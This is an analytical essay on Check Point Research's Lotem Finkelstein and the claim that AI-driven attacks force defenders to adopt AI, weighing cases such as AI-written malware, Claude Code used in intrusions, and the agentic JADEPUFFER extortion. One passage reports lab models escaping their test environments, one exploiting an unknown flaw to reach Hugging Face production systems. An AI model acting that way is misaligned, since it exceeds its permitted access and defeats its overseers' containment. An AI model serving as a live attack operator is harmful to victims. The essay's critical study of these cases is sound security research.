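# Lotem Finkelstein on AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

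## Finkelstein's role, public statements and argument

Lotem Finkelstein is Vice President of Check Point Research, the threat intelligence arm of the Israeli security company Check Point Software Technologies. Threat intelligence means finding out who attacks computer networks and how, so that others can block the same attacks. Finkelstein signed the introductions to the company's two annual reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and security, in 2025 and 2026, and has commented on the subject in press releases. Finkelstein argues that attackers are adopting AI quickly and that defenders have to adopt it too to keep pace.

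Finkelstein was an officer in Israeli military intelligence from 2005 to 2012, according to the career profile in The Org's *Lotem Finkelstein*, and then studied communication systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. They joined Check Point in 2015, while still a student. They worked there first as a malware analyst and as a team leader, and took over the threat intelligence department in 2018, according to a conference biography, InfoconDB's *Lotem Finkelstein*. Some pages spell the name differently, including Security Informed's *Lotem Finkelsteen*, which gives the title Group Manager of Threat Intelligence. Finkelstein was Director of Check Point Research by April 2025 and Vice President by mid-2026.

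The unit investigates attacks and publishes its findings. Its earlier subjects include a six-year surveillance operation, which it traced to Iran, and the rush to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers. For the first AI report, staff searched criminal forums on the dark web, used data from a Check Point product that monitors employees' use of AI services, and reviewed how the unit's own researchers work with AI, according to Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025).

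Check Point began with the firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving a network. It launched its first in 1994, a year after the company was founded (Yaniv Halperin, *צ'ק פוינט חוזרת למקורות* ["Check Point returns to its roots"], 2026). It now also sells protection for cloud services, email and employees' devices, and says it has more than 100,000 organisations as customers. The research unit's findings feed ThreatCloud AI, the commercial system that analyses threat data and determines what the company's products block.

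### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access or cause harm. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to attack. A flaw is called a zero-day if no fix exists when somebody finds it or first exploits it. Normally the software's maker then issues a fix, which every customer has to install. The patch window is the time between the flaw becoming known and the fix being installed. Customers are most exposed during this window because attackers can read about the flaw while customers' systems still have it.

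Threat prevention means blocking an attack before it takes effect, rather than detecting it afterwards. Check Point has long sold its products as "prevention-first". The offence–defence balance is the broader question of whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given each side's costs and speed.

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text that can write and analyse prose and computer code. ChatGPT is the most familiar product of this type. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, it might scan a network, read the result, choose the next command and run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

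### What Finkelstein has said, and when

Check Point Research was writing about the use of AI by both attackers and defenders before any of Finkelstein's statements on the AI reports. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022), in *OpwnAI*, tried to assemble a complete attack without writing any of its code themselves. They asked ChatGPT to write a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into opening something harmful, in the name of a web-hosting company, and then to revise it to urge the reader to download an Excel file. ChatGPT also wrote the macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, that would fetch further code. The first attempt was naive, but the researchers got a better one by asking again. Codex, an OpenAI system that turned English into code, supplied the remaining parts, including a reverse shell, which gives an attacker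 remote control of the victim's computer, and a check for whether the program was running in an isolated test environment like those security analysts use. In a further experiment, the researchers built a program that sent plain English instructions from an infected machine to Codex and ran the code it returned.

The defensive half of the article is much thinner. Codex wrote two short functions, one to help an analyst find web addresses inside files and one to query VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, for the number that flag a given file. Ben-Moshe and colleagues conceded that better free versions of both already existed, and noted that simple procedures could stop the attack they had just built. They closed by advising defenders to be "vigilant and cautious about adopting this technology quickly", or they would end up "one step behind the attackers".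 The advice is muddled, because caution and speed conflict, but the warning about falling behind suggests that the researchers wanted defenders to hurry. The conclusion that Finkelstein later voiced was therefore already circulating at the unit by 2022, when the evidence for it was a laboratory demonstration and two short scripts.

Finkelstein made the case in their own name in April 2025, when Check Point launched its first AI Security Report at the RSA Conference, a large annual US security conference. The launch announcement, Security Solutions Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* (2025), quotes them twice. In one quotation, Finkelstein said that criminals' swift adoption of AI "is already reshaping the threat landscape" and forecast the rise of digital twins, AI replicas that imitate a person's thinking and behaviour as well as their appearance and voice. In the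 other, they stated the argument's conclusion most directly, saying that security teams must "match the pace of attackers" and should do so by "integrating AI into their defences".

They also signed the introduction to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), under a heading that included the phrase "Cyber Offenders and Defenders". Finkelstein wrote there that AI threats were "no longer theoretical" and that attackers benefit from the spread of AI both by using it to improve their own work and by targeting the organisations and people who have started using it. The same page includes the question of how defenders can use AI to protect their organisations "more effectively", and Finkelstein listed AI tools that "fight fire with fire" among the report's topics.

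In January 2026 Finkelstein gave another press comment, for Check Point's annual Cyber Security Report. Check Point Research's second AI report, *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), followed in the middle of the year, and Mousicos (2026) covered it on 17 July in *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report*. Finkelstein's signed introduction to the report, headed "When AI Stopped Assisting and Started Operating", is the fullest statement of their view of attackers. Finkelstein wrote that a year earlier the unit had described AI as a "force multiplier" that made existing techniques faster, cheaper and more accessible, but that AI had now "crossed into the live attack chain". The body of the report calls this role the live attack operator, meaning AI that carries out steps of an intrusion itself while the intrusion is under way. Finkelstein cited intrusions, malware and breaches of government agencies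 from the previous twelve months in support, and concluded that the expertise barrier between capable attackers and the rest "has been compressing steadily".

In that introduction, Finkelstein says that in most of the cases the AI's part in the attack came to light through the attacker's own mistakes or monitoring by the AI provider, not through the victim's security measures. This shows that victims are poor at recognising AI in an attack, but not how often they stop such attacks, since a victim may notice an intrusion and remove the intruder without ever learning that an AI model issued the commands.

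The other half of the introduction concerns companies' own use of AI. Finkelstein reported that high-risk prompts, meaning requests to AI services that could leak sensitive data, had doubled in a year, and that the average organisation runs ten AI applications a month, many of them without formal approval. Finkelstein wrote that security practice had not kept up with adoption. The point was about office software and AI infrastructure in general, but it could also apply to AI that a company buys for its defence. Finkelstein called on defenders to use AI in 2025, when the unit still regarded AI as an aid to attackers, but did not repeat the call in this introduction, which describes AI as running attacks.

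Finkelstein was also due to give a talk, "The Frontier AI Shift", at Check Point Engage 2026, one of the company's own events. The abstract in Check Point's programme listed a live demonstration, lessons from a "Frontier AI Models Readiness Program", and discussion of models that can infer weaknesses in a product from very little context. Because the abstract was meant to promote the session, it is not evidence of what Finkelstein said there.

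The record consists mainly of reports and short press statements for the launch of a publication. Finkelstein does not take up an objection or argue the case at length in any of the AI statements above. Colleagues do most of the explaining. Sergey Shykevich presented the findings of the 2026 report, with Shahar Tal and Ofir Israel, in the webinar that accompanies Check Point's *From Assistant to Operator*. Israel also spoke, with three other employees, at the webinar for Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025*. Some colleagues also make stronger claims than Finkelstein does. IT-Online reported that Nadav Zafrir, the chief executive, told an audience in Paris that frontier AI had put the attacking capability of a nation state within reach of almost anyone. Finkelstein claims only that the barrier is steadily compressing, and evidence against Zafrir's claim would not necessarily count against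 that.

### The argument in four steps

With the gaps filled in from colleagues' remarks and unsigned company text, the argument runs:

1. AI already makes attacks faster, cheaper and less dependent on skill.
2. Defence at human speed cannot keep up with such attacks.
3. AI-based threat prevention can keep up.
4. Defenders must therefore adopt AI.

Finkelstein himself claims in the 2026 introduction that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and easier. In the unsigned chapter that follows, Check Point Research writes more specifically that AI now does in minutes work that once took a skilled attacker hours or days. The same passage describes the attack techniques as "mostly familiar", which is a large concession. If the techniques are old, known defences should still work wherever defenders apply them in time, so the rest of the argument has to rest on speed and volume.

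The claim that people cannot defend at that speed comes almost entirely from others at the company. Adam Ely, who runs its AI security business, said at a media roundtable in Singapore that security teams would have some time to respond to a human intruder, but that with AI agents "the damage is already done" by the time they find out (quoted by Mousicos). In Daily Guardian's *Check Point warns*, a company representative named Israel predicts that subtle, AI-generated alerts would overwhelm human teams. Jonathan Zanger, the chief technology officer, pointed in Paris to how soon attackers exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities. According to IT-Online, the median delay fell from about a year in 2021 to under a day by early 2026. Finkelstein comes closest to the claim in the phrase about matching the pace of attackers, which presupposes that a gap exists or soon will. Finkelstein does not say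 in the AI reports' introductions or the 2025 announcement that human defenders are bound to lose.

Finkelstein's own words offer the least support for AI-based prevention. His phrase "fight fire with fire" appears in a list of contents, without evidence. The fuller argument is in the unsigned last chapter of the 2025 report, where Check Point Research calls AI "your most valuable tool" for detecting and preventing threats and describes ThreatCloud AI. The figures there cover the size of the system, such as the number of networks that send it data, but not the share of attacks it stops or the share that a defence without AI would have missed. Amit Weigman, an AI specialist at the company, went further in Check Point's *We See Threats Before They Hit*. He said that defenders who use AI to model attackers and automate their responses can "flip the script", which would mean gaining an advantage,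 whereas Finkelstein had asked only for parity.

The conclusion is also Finkelstein's, from April 2025, and a blunter version appears in the company's unsigned text: "Attackers automate with AI, and so should you." In that form the inference is too quick, because attackers' use of a tool does not show that defenders need the same tool. Installing fixes sooner or making identity checks stricter, which Check Point itself recommended when it announced the 2025 report, might also weaken an AI-driven attack. Getting from the first step of the argument to the last requires showing that such measures fall short and that AI makes up the difference, the two steps about which Finkelstein has said least.

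In the conclusion, "integrating AI into their defences" could mean using an assistant that helps an analyst write firewall rules, or a system that blocks traffic without human approval. The last chapter of the 2025 report covers both, under the headings "Security with AI" and "Security by AI", along with "Security for AI", the protection of a company's own AI tools from leaks and misuse. The assistant is fairly easy to justify, because little goes wrong if a person checks its work. However, the claim that humans are too slow supports the autonomous system, whose mistakes take effect before anyone has checked them.

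Check Point profits if customers accept the conclusion. Each of the three headings in that chapter introduces one of its products. In February 2026 the company reorganised its strategy around security for the AI age and, as part of the change, bought two start-ups, Cyclops Security and Cyata, according to Security Boulevard's *Check Point Unveils a New Security Strategy for Enterprises* (2026). It also sells a service on the ground that AI-driven attacks can outpace periodic testing and static defences, according to its *AI Threat Readiness*. In July it announced that customers would be able to get AI security directly through its firewall. The same day, it reported what Halperin called stagnation, or stability, in revenue and net profit per share. The argument could still be right despite the commercial motive, and a company that monitors so many networks may well see a change in attacks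 early. But Check Point also selects the cases and holds the customer data behind many of its figures, so evidence from organisations that do not sell the defences it recommends deserves extra weight.

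## How fast attackers have adopted AI

Whether AI already makes attacks faster, cheaper and less reliant on skill depends on how attackers use it. The simplest use is preparation, such as researching a target or writing an email to fool an employee. Attackers can also have a model write malware (harmful software), which they then run themselves. Or they can let an AI agent carry out steps of an intrusion, choosing commands and reacting to the results.

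In April 2025, most of the evidence concerned the use of AI to prepare attacks and build malware. Check Point Research described AI-built malware as "still maturing", which fit the idea of AI as a force multiplier. In a January 2026 announcement (Check Point, 2026), Finkelstein said that attackers were automating more of their work, "with early signs of autonomous techniques emerging". By July, Finkelstein and colleagues were writing that AI had entered live attacks. This change of view rests on a handful of cases, some of which are much better evidence than others.

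### AI that writes malware

Criminals were experimenting with ChatGPT within about five weeks of its release. In January 2023, Ben-Moshe and colleagues reported three examples from underground forums. One user had posted a program that searched a computer for 12 common types of file, then copied and uploaded them unencrypted. Another, known as USDoD, shared an encryption script and said that it was their first script and that OpenAI's model had helped. The script would have needed fixes before it could work as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A third user was working on a dark web marketplace, but the published code only looked up cryptocurrency prices. The researchers called the tools "pretty basic".

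Two years later, in late 2024, a ransomware group called FunkSec emerged. It claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other group, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Its malware appeared to be partly AI-written. Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told Raconteur that the malware's author admitted using generative AI and claimed to be "a developer and not a coder", someone who knew what the program should do but relied on AI and other people to produce it. However, much of the data that FunkSec leaked came from older hacktivist campaigns, and Shykevich thought that its rise might be a branding exercise. The case suggests that an inexperienced programmer can now produce ransomware with AI's help, but it provides little evidence of how much damage FunkSec did.

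VoidLink, which Check Point Research reported in January 2026, is a stronger case. It is a system for controlling hacked Linux computers, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. The researchers first thought a team had built it over several months. Then the developer accidentally exposed their working process, which showed that one person had written detailed specifications and had a commercial AI coding tool, TRAE SOLO, write, test and refine the code. The code reached about 88,000 lines in under a week. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) concluded that AI-assisted malware development had reached "operational maturity".

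This is a large gain in speed, but it is weaker evidence of a gain in skill, because someone who can specify an attack framework in detail and supervise its construction probably already knew a lot about such frameworks. The case study in the *AI Security Report 2026* also names no victim of VoidLink.

Government-linked groups also use AI to write malware. Check Point Research lists a Pakistan-linked group that mass-produced disposable malware to use against Indian government systems, and a Russian-linked group that used ChatGPT and Gemini to build malware for operations against Ukraine. In most cases the finished program contains no AI and behaves like any other malware.

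A rarer type of malware queries an AI model while running on the victim's computer. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the first known example, the Russian-linked LAMEHUG, in July 2025. Ben-Moshe and colleagues had built something similar in their laboratory in December 2022, about two and a half years before the technique was reported in a real attack. Check Point Research still regards LAMEHUG and PromptLock, a similar ransomware program, as closer to proofs of concept than to widely used tools.

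### AI that runs parts of an intrusion

In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed a Chinese-linked espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, against about 30 organisations. That is the number targeted, not the number breached. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reportedly did 80–90% of the tactical work, including scouting networks, exploiting flaws, collecting passwords, moving from machine to machine and sorting the data. That percentage is Anthropic's own, and outsiders had little means of checking it. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other investigators look for the same intruder.

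The breach of nine Mexican government agencies is much better documented, because investigators recovered material from the attacker's servers. Electronics Era attributes the findings to the security company Gambit. A single operator, working from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, exposed about 400 million records, including tax, patient and electoral data. The operator used Claude Code to help write exploits, gain further access and map the networks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and its output supplied new tasks for Claude. The operator typed 1,088 instructions and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

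Finkelstein seems to be describing this case when they write of AI generating thousands of commands across dozens of sessions "with minimal human direction". The figures do not quite support that description, since they come to about five commands per instruction and 32 instructions per session, or roughly 20 instructions a day for seven weeks. The operator directed the AI throughout, and the AI supplied labour and technical knowledge that would otherwise have required a team. Finkelstein also writes that "criminal groups" breached government agencies, but this one operator carried out the only criminal breach of that kind in the report's chapter on attacks.

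AI played a less direct part in the break-ins in another operation, Bissa Scanner. The platform scanned millions of web addresses for a single flaw and compromised more than 900 systems. Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, helped the operator understand and repair the scanner's code and decide which victims to pursue. Check Point Research stretches the term "AI as Live Attack Operator" by applying it to this case, since it acknowledges that AI was "one step back from the exploitation layer".

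The best evidence of autonomy comes from an extortion attack that *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described on 1 July. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company. The intruder entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

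At one point the intruder created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent a 15-line program that deleted the account and recreated it correctly. Clark argues that a person would have taken much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. The intruder's programs were also full of plain-English comments explaining why each step was worth taking, which models add by default but people seldom write in throwaway code. The comments show only that a model wrote the programs, so the timing is better evidence that nobody was approving each step.

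But the extortion was badly done. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developer documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, although Clark could not rule out that the operator controlled it. Clark found none of the techniques new or sophisticated, and the flaw used against the database server's configuration service dated from 2021. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* noted that the agent "still needed a human in the loop", and Clark could not establish where it had obtained the database password.

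Check Point's digest for July and August, published in September, describes JADEPUFFER as the first confirmed case of "agentic ransomware". A person started the attack and a model ran the rest, according to the digest's Japanese announcement, *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表 サイバー脅威はAIをめぐり新たな段階へ* (2026). Separately, a ransomware affiliate, a criminal who attacks victims with another group's software, used an AI coding assistant to support attacks on at least six organisations. Criminals were using the same kind of tool for extortion less than a year after Anthropic's disclosure about state-linked spies.

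Yet Check Point Research opened that digest by saying the period's defining development came "not from attackers but from the AI labs themselves". Models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached live systems outside their test environments. In one incident, an OpenAI model found and exploited an unknown vulnerability on its own and got into production systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 steps in that incident, while JADEPUFFER sent its targets a little over 600 programs. The two counts measure slightly different things, but they suggest that models can do considerably more than criminals are known to have done with them. Check Point says this gap is steadily narrowing.

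### The criminal market

In April 2025 Check Point Research warned of the rise of "Dark LLMs", chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT that sellers advertise on criminal forums as hacking tools and often offer by subscription. It has since revised its view, as the chatbots had lost popularity by mid-2026. Users found them technically weak, and serious operators largely left them to beginners. A breach at WormGPT also exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers.

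Attackers could instead run a freely available model on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them or close their accounts. Criminals increasingly discuss this, but Check Point Research found that those who had tried it complained of worse performance, more mistakes and expensive hardware. As of mid-2026, most had gone back to commercial services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though that could change quickly if free models improve.

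Check Point Research analysed the internal messages of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group. Its members compared commercial models and preferred those with the fewest restrictions. They talked about using a model of their own to go through stolen data, but admitted they did not know how. The administrator used AI to help build a management tool for the group in three days, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

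Check Point Research calls The Gentlemen "an ordinary, mid-tier criminal group", an odd description of a group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. In June it overtook its rival Qilin in the company's ransomware figures (*Threat Intelligence News*, 2026). AI may have contributed to that success, but the messages show only that it saved a competent administrator some time.

The claim about skill holds up better for fraud, where criminals can buy a finished service with the AI built in. EvilTokens, for example, sells a phishing service that uses fake login pages. Once a victim falls for one, an AI model reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picks out account numbers, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. A second model drafts a fraudulent payment request in the victim's writing style, and a third translates stolen emails for operators who do not read English. Customers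 need no knowledge of AI and little knowledge of fraud. After the security company Sekoia exposed the service, its operators announced more AI features.

Stolen access to AI has become a commodity as well. According to the September digest, one attacker collected nearly 3,000 keys and other credentials for AI accounts in seven weeks, from files exposed on more than 1,700 machines. As Clark points out, an attacker who runs an agent on somebody else's account pays almost nothing for it. This is some of the more concrete support for the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper. The case studies in the *AI Security Report 2026* do not give the total cost of an attack, with or without AI.

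### What the known cases leave out

Investigators learned of most of these operations through the attackers' blunders or an AI company's monitoring, so the known cases are not a representative sample. Careful attackers will be missing, as will most of those who use their own models, whose activity no AI company sees. This also weakens the finding that criminals mostly use commercial services, since Check Point Research acknowledges that much of what it knows about such abuse comes from the companies that run those services.

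AI-written malware is even harder to count. Nothing in VoidLink's code showed that AI had written it, and Check Point Research advises analysts to assume by default that AI helped make an attacker's tools. That may be sensible when investigating an attack, but it can't be used to measure adoption because it would count tools as AI-assisted without evidence. Criminals' own statements are also unreliable. Check Point notes that sellers on the forums use AI as a slogan to promote their services, regardless of what it contributes.

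Adoption could be much wider than the record suggests because some cases are hidden. But the record also overrepresents spectacular attacks, since security companies publish a breach of nine government agencies and not the thousands of routine attacks in which AI did little or nothing. None of these sources estimates what share of all attacks involves AI. Check Point Research recorded 33% more ransomware incidents in June 2026 than a year earlier, which would fit rapid adoption, but the figure does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

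Sophos, a rival company, reports findings on speed similar to Check Point's. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the company's own investigations and on observations across more than 625,000 customer organisations. It finds that AI lets both attackers and defenders "move faster through familiar operations", while evidence of entirely new types of attack "remains limited rather than absent". Sophos also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its evidence comes from a separate set of customers. The report supports Finkelstein's claims about speed more directly than those about expertise.

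### The digital twin forecast

Finkelstein's most specific prediction about attackers concerned impersonation. In April 2025 they said that "all signs point toward an imminent shift" to digital twins, which would copy a person's thinking as well as their face and voice. Finkelstein gave no date, but the twins were "just around the corner", according to the announcement carried by Security Solutions Media.

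About fifteen months later, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* described many AI lookalikes and soundalikes. A service called ATHR sells AI voices that phone customers of companies such as Google and Coinbase and persuade them to give up a one-time passcode, with no human caller. A North Korean-linked group reportedly used deepfake video calls to deceive cryptocurrency targets. Scam compounds in South-East Asia hire people to make video calls using computer-generated faces.

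Some of the evidence comes from outside the security industry. The operator of OnlyFake pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents. In a controlled study that Check Point Research cites, trained participants with an exceptional ability to recognise faces identified only 41% of AI-generated faces as fake, while ordinary viewers identified about 30%. The FBI attributes more than $250 million in losses to voice-enabled fraud, although such fraud need not involve AI.

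All of this concerns appearance and voice. In 2025 Check Point Research sorted fakes by medium and degree of automation. It found every combination either in a real incident or for sale, except video that holds a conversation with no person behind it. The video calls in the 2026 chapter are not examples of this, because a person in the scam compounds still does the talking.

Imitating how a particular person thinks is harder still, and the chapter describes no attack that did it. EvilTokens comes closest, but it copies a victim's writing style for an email and does not reproduce their judgement. In an investment scam that Check Point Research investigated, AI-generated characters made up nearly all of the roughly 90 members of each chat group, but they were not copies of real people. Finkelstein was right that impersonation would spread, but no documented attack has yet imitated a person's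 thinking, the feature that was supposed to set digital twins apart from deepfakes. Fraudsters may have little use for it, since a scripted phone call can obtain a passcode without modelling how the supposed caller thinks.

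## Whether defenders need AI to keep up

Speed matters most once an attacker is inside a network, because defenders then have to notice the intrusion and stop it before it does serious harm. In one incident that Check Point Research cites, an AI agent went from gaining a foothold to stealing a database in less than an hour. The JADEPUFFER agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds. A team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop either. The unsigned text of the 2026 report concludes that "security teams working at human speed cannot match that cadence", and that protection requires a prevention system built on frontier models.

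Other intrusions left defenders far more time. The operator who breached the Mexican agencies worked for about seven weeks, long enough for a person to notice. Much of defence also happens before anyone attacks. A company that has installed a fix does not need to react within seconds when someone tries to exploit the old flaw. A fast response does not have to involve AI either, since a simple rule can lock an account after ten wrong passwords. The claim about human speed is convincing for a fast intruder who is already inside, but much less so for defence as a whole.

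### How AI-based prevention works

ThreatCloud AI collects data using Check Point's products on networks, email, computers, phones and cloud services as sensors. According to Check Point Research, it continuously builds up intelligence about threats in the background and answers queries from the sensors in real time.

In a typical system of this kind, the background work includes training a classifier, a model that learns to tell harmful items from harmless ones using examples labelled by people or earlier systems. When an email arrives, the sensor picks out features such as the sender's address, the wording and the age of any linked website. The classifier turns these into a score, roughly the probability that the email is malicious, and the sensor blocks the email if the score is above a threshold. Check Point Research says ThreatCloud AI detects and blocks "without waiting for a human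 in the loop".

The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a message is malicious, *M* the harm from letting an attack through and *B* the harm from blocking a legitimate message. Blocking does less expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B*/(*M* + *B*). If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message, the system should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. Cutting off a hospital's patient records by mistake would do far more harm than losing an email, so an automatic system should need much stronger evidence before doing that.

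Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, so it stops 990 attacks, misses 10 and blocks 999 legitimate messages. Because malicious messages are so rare, slightly more than half of what the filter blocks is harmless, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all messages correctly.

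No team could do this by hand. At ten seconds a message, reading everything would take almost 2,800 hours. The work has to be automated, but email filters did that long before LLMs. If an older filter would have caught 970 of the attacks, the new one would catch 20 more. The 10 it misses also matter, since one successful email may be enough to let an intruder in. If attackers used AI to send ten times as many malicious messages, the same filter would miss 100, and more if they also used AI to find wording that gets past it.

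### What the tests measure

Check Point's advertisement *Strengthen Your Cyber Defenses with AI* credits AI with a 100% phishing prevention rate in a 2024 benchmark of firewalls by Miercom, a product-testing company. The advertisement does not say who commissioned the benchmark, how many phishing attempts it included or how many legitimate items the product blocked. The last omission is serious because a filter that blocked everything would also score 100%.

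Even if a product stops all of 100 test attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which in the example above would mean 30 missed attacks instead of 10. The benchmark also predates the intrusions that led Finkelstein to say that AI had entered live attacks, and a phishing test cannot show whether a product would stop an intruder who already has a valid password. Neither the 2025 report nor the 2026 report gives a detection rate for ThreatCloud AI.

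Independent testing of AI for defence has only recently begun. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attacks through a worldwide network of decoy systems, introduced its AI Cyber Index because security teams were turning to AI with "little evidence" to judge it by, according to GreyNoise's *Threat Insights*. The first version tests models on 145 problems in three evaluations. Models produce answers such as a detection rule or a list of evidence, which GreyNoise runs against recorded data and checks against its own labels. The index also reports time, cost and how often models refuse the task.

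This design is better than reporting a single prevention rate because it shows what a model gets right and the trade-offs involved. However, it compares AI models with one another on recorded data. A security team could use the results to choose a model, but not to tell how many intrusions it would prevent on a live network, or how it would compare with a well-run defence without it.

### How AI-run attacks came to light

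In most of the AI-run attacks that Finkelstein describes, the victim's own defences did not reveal the AI's role. This could mean that existing defences failed and that victims need better ones. However, Finkelstein does not say which defences the victims had, and if some already used AI-based products, these attacks would count against those products. The introduction also gives no example of an AI defence stopping a similar attack.

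Victims can also stop an attack without recognising that it used AI, and many such successes go unpublished because an attack that fails at the first step rarely becomes a case study. The observation therefore does not show that AI defences are useless, but it leaves their benefit unproven. Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations with and without AI defences on the number of successful intrusions, the time taken to remove intruders and the amount of legitimate activity blocked by mistake.

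When attackers use a commercial model, its provider can also help defend the victim by closing their accounts, without the victim having to buy anything. This may be more effective than trying to recognise AI-written commands on the victim's network.

### The campaign against Check Point's management servers

On 23 November 2026, GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* reported intrusions at at least 22 organisations that use Check Point's products. A management server is the console from which a company controls its firewalls, so anyone who takes it over can read every rule and switch protection off. GreyNoise confirmed activity between 17 October and 2 November by a group it calls GT13, which it has not linked to any known attacker.

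The intruders controlled 24 of these servers, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026). In early October they took over an unrelated file server and used it to collect the data they stole. In one victim's network they ran more than 100 management tasks, copying firewall databases and the files of the internal certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of machines on the network. They also created their own certificate and disabled the firewalls' protection by unloading security policies. Then they tried to spread to other systems using known flaws dating from 2020 to 2024.

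GreyNoise suspects that the group used AI agents for scanning, breaking in and controlling the hacked machines. ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* notes that this is unconfirmed. Some of the intruders' attempts failed, including a certificate task they launched on all 24 servers at once on 26 October.

How the intruders first got in is not settled. ThreatRoundup reports that Check Point told the news site BleepingComputer that the intruders had used an adapted version of a publicly available attack tool to exploit CVE-2026-16232, a flaw that lets an outsider log in as a full administrator. GreyNoise saw the intruders exploit that flaw, but only after they already had access, and "could not determine when or how" they had gained it. The accounts could both be true, because the intruders may have used the same flaw earlier without GreyNoise seeing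 it.

Another flaw could also have been the way in. The Hacker News' *Check Point Warns of Management Server Zero-Day Exploited in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reported a second flaw in the same type of server that let attackers run scripts without logging in. Attackers exploited it in July, and Check Point fixed it in September. No published evidence ties this flaw to GT13, but it is a reason not to treat the login flaw as the proven way in. Check Point may know more than outsiders because it works with its customers, but it also looks better if the cause is a flaw it had already fixed.

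Check Point had published the fix for the login flaw on 22 July, according to Rapid7. Check Point's *Security Advisory* (2026) acknowledged that attackers had already used the flaw against "a handful of customers with specific configurations", and urged all customers to install the update. It also presented the episode as a success for BLAST, a technology from the company's frontier AI readiness programme that looks for weaknesses "before they become real risks". BLAST may still have protected other customers, but attackers were already using the flaw, so the advisory is weak evidence that AI lets defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

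If Check Point is right about how the intruders got in, the fix had been available for 87 days when the activity GreyNoise confirmed began. Some of the 22 organisations may still have installed it promptly, because some intruders may have entered before 22 July and installing the fix would not have removed them.

### Updates and access limits

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-16232 Detail*, the US government's record of the login flaw, attackers could exploit it from outside only if the management server was reachable from the internet and its owner had not restricted Trusted Clients, the list of computers allowed to connect to it. In *Critical Improper Authentication Vulnerability Idenified in Check Point SmartConsole*, California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, told organisations to install the update as soon as possible, or to restrict that list until they could. The restriction is an ordinary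 setting that works however fast the attack is. If the login flaw was the way in, the restriction would have kept GT13 out without any AI.

A prevention system running on the firewalls might have done less, because an intruder with full administrative control can unload the policies that the firewalls enforce, as GT13 did. A separate monitor, perhaps using AI, might have raised the alarm, but ThreatRoundup's simpler advice to possible victims is to search the server's logs for unscheduled scripts, policy removals and certificate changes. A person could have done this during the two weeks or so that GreyNoise watched.

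GreyNoise has also studied intrusions in which attackers used several LLMs after exploiting the print-management program PaperCut. It found that AI made complex operations fast and efficient, but that agents could behave in ways their operators did not expect. It concluded that "traditional hardening does have a positive impact", meaning that measures such as closing unnecessary access still help against AI agents. GreyNoise does not sell Check Point's products, though it does sell threat intelligence. The study did not measure how much hardening helps or compare it with AI-based defence.

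The main objection to relying on basic measures is that organisations may not apply them in time. A separate attack on Check Point customers in Israel shows how little time they can have. Finkelstein wrote the company's account of it, according to IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026). The first wave began on 30 October, roughly a week after a fix became available. The attackers entered through the login page for remote workers, took full control of the gateway, the device that filters traffic into the network, and installed a backdoor made for Check Point equipment. They then moved to a server that hosts other machines and ran a wiper, a program that destroys data.

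Many organisations take longer than a week to test and install an update, so they need protection in the meantime. Check Point recommends virtual patching, which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw without changing the vulnerable software. AI might help to write and deploy the blocking rules sooner. However, finding signs of the attack did not require AI, because the login page's software crashed hundreds of times during the same period, which indicated repeated attempts to break in. The Israeli case is good evidence that defenders need speed and automation, but it does not show that the automation has to use a frontier model.

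Check Point's advice to security chiefs is less dramatic than its advice about prevention systems. Fred Streefland, who wrote the chapter of the 2026 report that gives this advice, says AI has brought security chiefs more challenges than ever but "the basics still stayed the same". He says a risk assessment remains the foundation of a security strategy.

### Prevention and resilience

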